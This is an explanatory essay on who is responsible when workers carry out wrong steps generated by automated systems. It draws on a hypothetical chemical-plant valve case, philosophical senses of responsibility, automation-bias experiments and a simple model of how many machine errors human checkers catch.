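# Responsibility when people carry out procedures generated by AI and other automated systems

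## Who does what when a person follows a machine's steps

People at work carry out many steps that a machine has chosen for them. A pilot climbs because of an alert from a collision-avoidance system, a nurse gives a dose that a program has calculated, and a courier drives a route chosen by an app. Sometimes the step is wrong, the person carries it out anyway, and somebody gets hurt. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have all written about who is then responsible, though they don't always mean the same thing by "responsible".

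A machine-generated procedure is an instruction or series of steps that a machine selects, computes or writes for a specific situation. The executor is the person who carries it out, whether with a wrench or at a keyboard.

### From data to effect

In a hypothetical chemical plant, water flowing through a pipe cools the reactor, and a program compares readings from flow meters at each end of the pipe. One afternoon the far meter reads a fifth lower than the near one. Under the program's rules, that difference means a leak, so it sends an instruction to a technician's tablet to close valve 12, which supplies the reactor's cooling water. She closes it fully. But the pipe isn't leaking; the far meter has drifted and is giving a false reading. Ten minutes later the reactor overheats, and a jet of steam burns a colleague.

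The technician is the executor. The developer is the organisation that builds the system issuing the instructions, in this case a software company. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the executor's working conditions. Here, that is the company that runs the plant, which bought the program and requires technicians to act on its messages within two minutes.

Safety engineers have a standard diagram for such a case. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for finding hazards in complex systems, shows a controller that sends commands to a physical process and receives feedback from it. The controller relies on a process model, a stored picture of the process's state. Accidents often occur when this model is incorrect, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. In the plant, the program's model included a leak that did not exist, and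 the program made no further mistake in producing its message.

Teaching slides from IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, describe a similar hazard, in which a computer closes a water valve while a catalyst valve is open. The slides mark the points where the control loop can fail, including the sensor, the process model, the control algorithm and the actuator, which physically moves the valve. The technician takes the actuator's place in the loop, but unlike an actuator, she can also look for a thermometer, phone the control room or decline. The question of her responsibility arises only because she has these options.

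Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe. In the plant, the message might not come when the pipe is leaking, it might come when the valve should stay open, it might come too late or out of sequence, or the instruction to keep the valve shut might last too long. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) treats separately the commands that never arrive, or that someone ignores or carries out badly. So an investigator has to ask both whether the message was wrong and whether the technician did what it called for. Here the message was wrong, and the harm came from the technician carrying it out properly.

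### Executing, approving and supervising

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work that can be automated into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. The plant's program performed the first three and left the technician to implement the action. If valve 12 had a motor that the program ran only after she pressed "yes", she would be approving a machine's action. If the motor ran by itself while she watched a screen with a stop button, she would be supervising.

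The valve stays open if an executor does nothing or an approver never presses the button, but it closes if a supervisor does nothing. Unlike the approver, the executor cuts off the water by hand, and she may be standing close enough to notice something that no sensor reports.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea teleoperation to a five-level scale for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools, messages or people. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) introduced the five-level scale, which names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver gives approval in specified risky situations, and the observer can only monitor. None of the five quite fits the technician, because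 Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services, and she requested nothing. Their collaborator carries out some of the work, but also requested it and helped to plan it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) fits her case better because it separates a task layer, where people do the work with an AI system, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. One person can fill both roles. For example, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool may also override its errors and report them. If the plant tells its technicians to check every message before acting, it has given them an oversight role too, perhaps without extra time for it.

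### Where the steps come from

In the simplest arrangement, people write the steps in advance and software only selects which set to show. For example, a plant's engineers might write a nine-step leak procedure that opens on a technician's tablet whenever the meters disagree. The developer, the deployer's safety staff, a regulator and the technician could all have read every step months earlier. But none of them could have known which procedure would appear on a given day, so their review does little to prevent the software from selecting the wrong one, such as the leak procedure when the actual problem is a drifting meter.

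Software can also compute an instruction, such as "close valve 12 to 40 per cent", by applying fixed rules to sensor data. The figure does not exist until the readings come in, but the developer can read the rules beforehand and test them on thousands of made-up readings. The deployer's engineers can do the same if the contract gives them access. The technician can learn in training which kinds of message to expect, but not which particular message will appear.

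When a language model writes a procedure, the person carrying out the steps may be the first human to read them. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the testbed's sensor readings as sentences, together with limits such as 80°C for the coolant loops. The model wrote a procedure for the operator to move the rod in steps of 5 per cent, hold for 30 seconds each time, watch certain temperatures, and stop at 80 per cent rod position to decide how to go on. It also flagged impossible readings such as negative flow rates, but that kind of check might not catch a meter that is wrong by a fifth.

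Composed steps can also be flawed as written. In *StepBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents understand procedures, the judging guidelines count a set of steps as critically flawed if, for instance, one step contradicts another or the goal, or if the whole is too vague to use. Judges compare the steps with a reference procedure known to work. They can spot incoherence without the reference, but they need it to see where a step departs from a sound procedure. A person following newly composed steps usually has no such reference.

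Automatic checks could stand in for the missing reader, but they were still uncommon in process plants by mid-2026. *From Detection to Action* (2026) reports that actions proposed by language models rarely come with an auditable trace or an explicit check against interlocks, the devices that block dangerous combinations of settings.

Some systems combine predetermined actions with generated explanations. In *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026), a table specifies the action for each fault, and a language model writes the operator's explanation using only the fault, the equipment and the required action. People could therefore read the action in advance, but not the wording of the explanation. The researchers found no invented equipment or spurious failures in the explanations, though their evaluation was qualitative.

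### How free the executor is

Employers and regulators set different rules on whether a person must follow a machine's instructions. In some cases the person carrying them out must obey, as in the plant, where workers can be disciplined for ignoring a message. In others she must obey except in an emergency, or she may treat the message as advice and refuse it.

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas describe the emergency exception with an example that involves only people. Pilots must generally obey air traffic controllers, but they may disobey when the safety of the flight requires it, and they keep final authority over the aircraft. Leveson and Thomas write that "control is different from obedience" and that a designer may not want people to obey every command.

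Discretion is the executor's real power, given time, knowledge and rules, to refuse or change a step. A technician has very little of it if the rules allow refusal but there are only two minutes to decide, no view of the reactor's temperature and no other way to stop a leak. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) call such an option a pseudo-choice. In their simulated drone flights, some participants could select only one action or reject everything, and rejecting everything could not resolve the emergency. Automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, can narrow discretion further.

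### Four senses of "responsible"

The question of who was responsible for the burn can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the main senses of "responsibility", and later writers mostly build on his list. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, summarizes four of them as "your job, your doing, your liability, your fault".

Causing is the broadest. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts anyone who was a cause, however minor. It uses a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. One such set for the burn contains the drifted meter, the leak rule, the message, the turned handwheel and the running reactor. If any one of these were missing, the rest would not suffice. The technician is therefore one of many causes.

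Duties come with roles. Porter and colleagues distinguish tasks from moral and legal duties, and hold that an AI system can have only tasks. No legal system treats it as a person, and in their view it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise. A company therefore cannot transfer its duty of care to a program. They also say that a duty should be achievable with the support available and should not conflict with the person's other duties. A two-minute limit, for example, can make it hard to fulfil a duty to check every message.

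Deserving blame is different from having to explain oneself. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, points out that a person who damages a neighbour's car owes the neighbour an account of how it happened, and that the account may clear the person completely. The technician likewise owes her burned colleague an explanation, and whether she deserves blame depends on what that explanation is.

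Legal liability includes owing compensation and, as *What's my role?* (2024) notes, being subject to court orders and punishment. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer typically pays for an employee's wrongs, and *What's my role?* allows this even where the employer made no causal contribution. Porter and colleagues, however, list causation as a necessary condition of liability. The two positions are compatible if the causal requirement applies to the employee who did the wrong and the law then makes the employer pay.

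### The control and knowledge conditions

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew or should have known what was at stake. Duff gives two examples in which I break your vase but don't deserve blame. In the first, a running child knocks me into the vase, so I lack control. In the second, I open a door and hit the vase you had just put behind it, so I lack knowledge.

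The encyclopedia's own example resembles the valve case. John presses a wall button, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, he plausibly has to be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow and, some philosophers add, what else he could do. If he thinks the button is a light switch, he doesn't meet the first condition. The technician knew that she was closing valve 12 but not that she was cutting off the cooling of a running reactor, although these were the same action.

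Ignorance does not always excuse a person. John may have thrown away the instruction booklet without reading it, and the technician may have skipped the training session on what valve 12 feeds. Any blame would then derive from those earlier choices.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts Harry Frankfurt's 1969 challenge to the control condition. In his example, Jones does something for his own reasons, unaware that Black would have made him do it if he had wavered. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Opponents reply that such examples either assume determinism, which is the point in dispute, or leave Jones some alternative. If Frankfurt is right, a strict rule does not by itself excuse a technician who saw the danger and would gladly have closed the valve without the rule.

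### Four answers at one valve

A few more facts about the plant show how the four senses of responsibility differ. The technician could not see the reactor's temperature from where she stood and had no time to ask. The plant's instrument engineer had a duty to calibrate the meters every six months and did so, but the drift began afterwards. A manager at the software company knew that the program never checked whether a reactor was running before it sent a message to shut off the water, but sold it without a warning. Local law requires employers to pay for injuries at work, whoever is at fault.

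The technician's action was one of many causes of the burn. She arguably met the control condition, since she could have left the wheel alone, but she did not meet the knowledge condition. The engineer had the duty concerning the faulty meter and fulfilled it. The manager deserves blame because the sale of the program helped cause the burn, and the manager knew of the flaw and was free to warn the buyer. The company that runs the plant owes the compensation. Blaming the technician alone would make her what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator who is blamed for the failure of a system she barely controlled.

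If a large thermometer beside valve 12 shows that the reactor is running hot, and the worker has ten minutes, the training to read it and the right to refuse, then she meets both conditions and shares the blame with the manager. What the company owes the burned colleague does not change.

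## Why people carry out wrong instructions

A thermometer beside valve 12 helps only if the technician looks at it and believes it over the message on her tablet. In the 1990s, psychologists began testing whether people do this, mostly in simulated cockpits, because computers had by then taken over much of a pilot's navigating, fuel planning and fault-finding. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes several of these experiments, which were part of her four years of work with Kathleen Mosier on what they called automation bias.

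Mistakes in relying on automated systems can be sorted into two kinds. A person makes a commission error by carrying out a wrong machine instruction despite available information that contradicts it. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. Suppose a machine issues a wrong instruction to close a reactor's cooling valve. If the technician closes it even though a thermometer shows that the reactor is hot, she makes a commission error. If the cooling water instead stops by itself and she misses the rising temperature because no message alerts her, she makes an omission error. If she follows the wrong instruction with no thermometer in sight, she makes neither error, because nothing available to her contradicts it.

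### Eighty students and an aid that was usually right

In Skitka's Study 1, 80 undergraduates each sat alone at a computer and did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. At the same time, they had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, whenever a gauge moved into its red zone, and whenever three gauges did so together. There were 100 such events over eight flights of just over eight minutes each.

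Half of the students also had an automated aid, which displayed events and directives in a corner of the screen. It handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to report six, and gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted on the other six. Skitka had told these students that the aid could miss events or be wrong, and that their other instruments were always accurate. Afterwards, all of them still remembered that the instruments were accurate. So any student who checked the gauges and the map had enough information to refuse a wrong directive.

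Students who used an automated aid carried out an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Nine of the 39 students in the analysis carried out all six, and only one refused every time. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Students without the aid missed an average of only 0.18 of the same events, which makes it hard to blame the misses on boredom or a difficult display.

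Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Some entries are calculated by subtraction from the averages Skitka reports.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
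| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka reports that the aided students were 65 per cent accurate on the unannounced events, but this conflicts with her other figures. The students missed an average of 2.44 events out of six, which leaves 3.56 correct responses, or 59 per cent, and the column adds up to her total of 88.67 only if 3.56 is used. She may have copied the wrong number, since 65 per cent is also the share of wrong directives that the students obeyed. The trade publication Aviation Today, describing the 1999 journal version, gives error rates of 65 per cent for wrong directives and 41 per cent for unannounced events, which agree with the averages.

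With the aid, users gave about eleven more correct responses on routine events and about six fewer on the twelve events where it failed. Every event counted the same in this game, so the aid helped overall. In a chemical plant, wrongly closing a single valve could easily do more harm than eleven routine successes do good. A deployer who looked only at average performance would see an improvement in both settings.

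### Effort, authority and handing over responsibility

The students followed most of the aid's wrong directives even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they estimated that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was right about 94 per cent of the time. A belief that the aid was nearly infallible therefore does not explain their obedience.

The students with the aid tracked the moving target no better than the others did, and they rated the work as equally difficult and their own effort as equally great. This makes it hard to defend them on the ground that they skipped checking to save attention for other things, though doing so may be sensible when an aid is right so often.

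Skitka also asked the students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. The more strongly they agreed, the more errors they made, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors (1 would be a perfect correlation). Believing that the aid made them more accurate correlated with errors about as strongly, at 0.44 and 0.59. But the students answered these questions after the flights, so someone who had pressed whatever button the aid named might have described that afterwards as off-loading. The study had 39 participants and did not experimentally control how responsible they felt, so the correlations can't show that handing over responsibility caused the errors.

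In the same table, students who thought wrong directives from the aid were more frequent made fewer errors of both kinds, with correlations of −0.35 for omission and −0.44 for commission. Skitka's text states the opposite, that those who found the aid most reliable erred least. The signs in her table don't support this, and the relationship they show is also more plausible.

Skitka gave Aviation Today several reasons why people might rely on a computer this way. People like mental shortcuts, and a computer offers an easy one. They also tend to work less hard in a group than alone, and may treat the computer as another member of the team. And they may defer to it as an authority smarter than they are, though the low estimates of the aid's reliability count somewhat against this explanation, at least for these students. Aviation Today also suggests that a pilot who hasn't been following events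 closely may doubt himself and assume the computer has information he has missed.

Later work supports the idea that effort matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked through an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Those with more favourable attitudes towards AI also made fewer corrections. For someone carrying out a procedure, the extra work of refusing can include phoning a supervisor, finding another way to do the job and explaining the delay.

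### The engine fire that wasn't there

Students who take part in experiments for course credit have little training and little at stake, so Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues also tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits.

The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. According to Aviation Today, the experimenters reminded them beforehand that a real engine fire has five other indicators besides a message from the crew-alerting system, the display that reports engine trouble. During the flight, the system falsely reported an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine.

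In a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots answered that a message from the alerting system was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the rule, so a lack of training doesn't explain what they did.

When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were also likely to remember cues that had not been there but would be expected in a real fire. This may have been an honest mistake, because a person who has just acted on an alarm can easily fill in the rest of a familiar pattern from memory.

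Asking people whether they looked at the contrary evidence is a poor way for researchers to find out, and accident investigators might run into the same problem. A technician who says that she checked the thermometer and it looked normal may be sincere but wrong about whether she checked or what she saw.

### Not looking, or looking and discounting

A person who makes a commission error may never look at the contrary evidence, or may look at it and give it too little weight. The difference matters for design because moving the thermometer next to the tablet could help if the technician never looks at it, but would do little if she sees it and trusts the program anyway.

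Skitka tried to separate the explanations by showing people the contrary evidence directly. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the scenario, which differed in how often the computer and the gauges were right (90, 80 or 50 per cent of the time) and how far away the nearest airport was.

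Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Because she varied the two sources' reliability in the same way, a student who didn't care which was the computer should average zero. The students averaged 0.01. They generally went with whichever source was more reliable, although some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

The averages were nearly the same in two further scenarios, at −0.01 for 69 students who imagined driving a car with a possible engine fault and 0.04 for 61 who imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that people don't discount gauges just because a computer contradicts them. In her view, people make commission errors because they act before checking the gauges, which makes these errors fundamentally similar to omission errors.

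I think Skitka's evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The students in the scenarios had read the contrary evidence, had exact percentages for each source and had nothing else to do. People under those conditions show no general preference for computers. The scenarios don't show whether the students with joysticks, or the pilots with a fire warning, looked at the contrary evidence. Skitka infers that they didn't look by ruling out that they saw the evidence and gave it less weight, but she ruled that out only for calm people reading a printed page.

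In the car and reactor scenarios, one source called for action and the other implied doing nothing, and students leaned towards whichever source called for action. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one was needed. This tendency was stronger when failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students leaned towards stopping in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one.

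Skitka acknowledges that the aids in her experiments consistently directed people to do something, while the gauges usually indicated doing nothing or doing something different. Some of the wrong directives that students obeyed in Study 1 (3.92 on average) may reflect a preference for acting over waiting, whatever the source of the directive. The same preference would affect most people who carry out machine-generated procedures, since the steps nearly always call for action.

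### Attention and experience

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey proposed a model of how attention affects people's use of automated systems. In their model, a person's attitude to machines, the system's reliability and the load of other tasks all affect how much attention the person gives to the raw data. When a reliable system and a heavy workload draw attention away from that data, the person understands the situation less well, and so overlooks problems the system fails to detect and follows its wrong instructions.

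The model also includes feedback from experience. Because the machine is usually right, not checking rarely has bad consequences, and the person checks even less the next time. A failure that the person notices leads them to check more.

Parasuraman and Manzey use "attention" to mean more than where a person is looking. The technician might look at the thermometer while thinking about the two-minute limit and not register that the reading is high. In experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012, commission errors seemed to come from incomplete checking, from discounting contrary information and from looking at that information without taking it in. So Skitka's explanation probably accounts for many commission errors, but not all.

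In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with a chatbot on a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. People who let more errors through tended to skip the task description at the start and to copy whole sections at a time, which suggests they weren't checking the answers. But some noticed that an answer might be wrong, hesitated, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it.

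Participants in that experiment had so little time that they needed the chatbot's help, so people with more time may behave like this less often. Copying and skipping were also only correlated with over-reliance in the logs, and may not have caused it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment mainly about feedback. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently right assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the consistently wrong one 21 per cent. When they never saw the correct answer, the right assistant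 persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the wrong one 48 per cent. The researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive in that case.

Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the beginning, and their reliance fell only when they saw that it had been wrong. This fits the part of Parasuraman and Manzey's model in which noticed failures make people more careful, but it gives less support to the idea that trust builds up through success. However, five conversations may be too few to show a habit that grows over months of work. The questions were also hard (students in an earlier trial got only 47 per cent of them right when choosing between two options), so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant's answers against.

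Jones and colleagues studied answers to questions, but timely feedback is at least as scarce for people who carry out instructions. The technician learned that closing valve 12 was a mistake only when steam burned her colleague. If the reactor had been shut down that day, the same wrong message would have done no harm, and she might have counted it as more evidence that the program was reliable.

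### Carrying out steps one doubts

Most of these explanations apply only to people who trust the machine or fail to think about it, but people also carry out instructions they distrust.

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people who knew Windows but were not security professionals to set up a work laptop with the help of a security chatbot. The participants carried out the steps themselves on a virtual computer. They chose a password, installed antivirus software, configured a firewall, decided whether to encrypt the drive and set the screen lock. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters, running several antivirus programs at once or turning off the screen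 lock.

Participants completed 16 of the 30 bad-advice tasks as the chatbot recommended, yet they distrusted the bad chatbot in 17 of the 28 cases where the researchers could classify their trust. One participant, who had never configured a firewall, followed the firewall instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness". Another, who said that such a chatbot should not be trusted to guide an average person through a secure set-up, opened the two firewall ports it recommended opening.

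These two people had a doubt about the chatbot's instruction, but they had no other instruction to compare it with and no obvious way to do the task without it. Neither "not looking" nor "discounting" describes them very well. They had little discretion, in the sense used for the technician, because refusing would have left the firewall unfinished.

The experiment partly put participants in that position, because they had no internet access and the task descriptions told them to work from the chatbot's advice. They may have followed bad steps because they thought the researchers wanted them to, and none of their own data was at risk. No group did the tasks without a chatbot, so some of the weak passwords might have appeared anyway. The result of 16 out of 30 came from only 15 people, so it can't be used to estimate how often employees would do the same. Still, workers given a new tool, a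 deadline and an unfamiliar job are often in a fairly similar position.

People's prior knowledge affected whether they accepted wrong instructions. Most of those told to turn off the screen lock saw that this was a bad idea, since it is easy to picture a stranger using an unlocked laptop. More people accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs because a second line of defence sounds sensible, although the programs can interfere with each other. Lit and colleagues suggest that people can question an instruction without detailed expertise, as long as they have some idea of their own to test it against.

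The most useful finding for written procedures is that people tended to trust the chatbot more when it correctly described where to find a setting, even if its advice about the setting was bad. One participant's trust rose during the screen-lock task, apparently because the directions to the settings panel were accurate, although this participant refused to turn off the lock. In a small pilot study, people who could not find a button where the chatbot had directed them became more doubtful of the chatbot in general.

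People can come to trust a procedure because the parts they can easily check are correct, and then extend that trust to the parts that matter more. A user finds out within seconds whether a button is where the instructions put it, but may not learn for months whether pressing it was wise. Similarly, a technician told to close valve 12 would notice at once if the valve didn't exist. She can also check whether the instructions describe its position correctly and give the right direction to turn the wheel, but none of these checks shows whether the valve should be closed.

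### Experts and people who decide first

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all used experts on tasks in their field. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online job marketplace, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The survey suggests that much of the measured bias may come from people who had no reason to check.

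That criticism is fair for much of the laboratory work, including Skitka's work with students. But it doesn't apply to the false engine fire, where the participants were pilots doing a pilot's job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. Expertise probably weakens the bias in many settings, but the pilots' behavior shows that it doesn't remove it.

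*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. Participants made an identification themselves and then received advice, in some cases from an AI system. They rarely switched to wrong AI advice (9.0 per cent in the public sample and 3.9 per cent among the cadets). Rejecting correct AI advice was more common in both groups.

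These rates are far below the 65 per cent of wrong directives that Skitka's students obeyed. The order of events may explain part of the gap. The participants had already committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so following it meant admitting a mistake. An executor usually gets the instruction first, sometimes before knowing there is anything to decide. The technician had no view about valve 12 until the instruction to close it appeared on her tablet.

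If that explanation is right, asking technicians to write down their own diagnosis before they see the program's message might reduce commission errors. But a two-minute limit may not leave time for this, and the extra step could lead technicians to reject more of the program's correct instructions. The second risk is a concern because the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but showed no similar improvement in accepting correct advice.

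## How many errors the executor catches

Writing down a diagnosis first, like any other check, reduces total errors only if the technician refuses more wrong instructions than correct ones. Treating her as a filter between the machine and the valve makes it easier to compare the two numbers.

### Seven errors removed, seven added

Let e be the share of the machine's instructions that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong instructions that the executor stops or corrects before harm follows. She also rejects a share f of the correct instructions, and each such rejection counts here as one error. The share of instructions that still end in an error is

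e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The left-hand term covers the wrong instructions she carries out, and the right-hand term covers the correct ones she refuses.

Suppose a machine issues 1,000 instructions, 2 per cent of them wrong, and the executor catches 35 per cent of the wrong ones, about the rate at which Skitka's students refused wrong directives in Study 1. She stops 7 of the 20 wrong instructions and carries out the other 13. If she also refuses 7 of the 980 correct instructions, she adds as many errors as she removes.

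| Out of 1,000 instructions | Nobody checks | c = 35%, f = 0 | c = 35%, f = 0.71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions carried out | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct instructions refused | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 13 | 20 |

So the check has no net benefit once she refuses one correct instruction in 140. In general, the break-even rate of wrongful refusals, f, is ec/(1 − e), which shrinks as the machine makes fewer errors. If the machine is wrong 0.2 per cent of the time and her catch rate stays the same, she can refuse only about one correct instruction in 1,400 before she does more harm than good.

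Treating every error as equally harmful is a big simplification. If carrying out a wrong instruction does as much harm as ten mistaken refusals, the break-even f in the example rises tenfold, to about 7 per cent. A refusal may do almost no harm if it means a five-minute phone call to the control room, but a great deal if the pipe really is leaking.

The catch rate also depends on what the executor can see. Every wrong directive in Skitka's experiment contradicted something on the screen, but in a real plant a message can be wrong even though nothing the technician can see contradicts it. If half of the wrong messages are like that, and she catches 35 per cent of the others, her overall catch rate is 17.5 per cent. Training might help her with the half she can detect, but she needs another instrument to detect the other half.

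### A test in which most suggestions were wrong

In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 participants, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured both missed errors and mistaken rejections. The full results are less one-sided than the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The researchers recruited participants online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, modelling the errors on ones that language models had made in the same task. Each participant saw ten tables, and the last seven counted towards the results. The suggested figures were wrong for four of those seven.

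The share of errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31 per cent of figures that were in the table but broke a definition rule, although the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. Only 21 per cent of people accepted one correct suggestion. To see that it was right, they had to know two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity.

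If the four types of error (counting wrong year and wrong category separately) were equally common, participants caught about two-thirds of the errors. Overall accuracy was between 66 and 68 per cent, so on that assumption they also rejected about a third of the correct suggestions. They still did more good than harm in this test, because 57 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, compared with about 33 per cent of the participants' answers.

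If a machine were wrong 2 per cent of the time, people checking 1,000 instructions at the same rates would miss about 7 of the 20 wrong ones and refuse more than 300 correct ones. Leaving out the difficult electricity question reduces the refusals to roughly 100, still five times the number of errors the machine made. These figures aren't a forecast, because people would presumably refuse less often if nearly everything they saw was correct. But a deployer who tests its staff on a batch full of planted errors could easily conclude that they are useful checkers when they would make things worse in ordinary work.

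The finding about attitudes also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. That tradeoff is worthwhile when four in seven suggestions are wrong, but it might not be when only one in fifty is.

Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong. These participants caught fewer errors, as the safety report says, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. They were slightly more accurate overall, at 68 per cent against 66, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. So making it more work to reject a suggestion changed which mistakes people made but had little effect on how many. Catching fewer errors would still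 make a plant less safe if a missed error there can burn somebody.

### Better machines and less checking

So far c has been a fixed number, but it may fall as the machine improves. Rarer errors would strengthen the feedback in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, and people who seldom check may also lose the skill to check.

Suppose a technician receives ten messages a day. If 2 per cent are wrong, she sees an error about once a week. If 0.02 per cent are wrong, she sees one about every two working years. If each check takes a minute and catches every error, she spends 50 minutes checking for each error she finds at the higher rate, and more than 80 hours at the lower rate. Even a conscientious person may start to doubt that the checks are worthwhile, particularly if a manager is tracking her time.

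People do seem to save effort in this way. In an online experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants who checked facts with the help of an AI's predictions put in less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated the precision of their own judgement. So a person can check less carefully and still overrule the AI when it is right, which lowers c without lowering f.

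That experiment concerns confidence on a particular question, though, while the argument about better machines concerns a long record of success. The evidence on the effect of such a record is weaker. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. But three suggestions are too few to establish a track record, and we can learn little from ten tables at about a minute each about how a technician treats a program after years of using it. In Skitka's Study 1, expecting wrong directives correlated with making fewer errors, which fits the argument but doesn't establish what caused what.

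Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes research indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. An executor probably needs the same skills to catch a wrong instruction. In the experiment by Lit and colleagues, people resisted bad security advice when they had some idea of their own to compare it with, and a technician who has followed a tablet for years has had fewer chances to form such ideas. Still, a loss of skill in pilots is only indirect evidence of how many errors executors catch.

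The catch rate can also fall without any change in the person, because the errors a better machine makes may be harder to catch. For example, if a program makes 10 obvious errors, which people catch 82 per cent of the time, and 10 subtle ones, which they catch 31 per cent of the time, people miss about 9 of the 20. If the developer then removes all the obvious errors, people miss about 7 of the remaining 10. The developer has halved the program's errors, but the number people miss has fallen by only about a fifth, and the catch rate has dropped from 57 to 31 per cent.

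A better machine can make the work safer even if people check its instructions less. In the original example, 13 of the 20 wrong instructions got through. If the machine made only 10 errors and the technician stopped checking, 10 would get through. When people catch 35 per cent of errors, any improvement that removes more than 35 per cent of them means fewer get through, even if all checking stops.

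The catch rate has further to fall where people check well. An executor who catches 95 per cent of 20 errors lets one through. If the machine's errors fall to 10 and her catch rate falls to 80 per cent, she lets two through. Improving the machine could therefore do the most damage in workplaces that have relied on careful checking, and the deployer might not notice for years because the errors are so rare.

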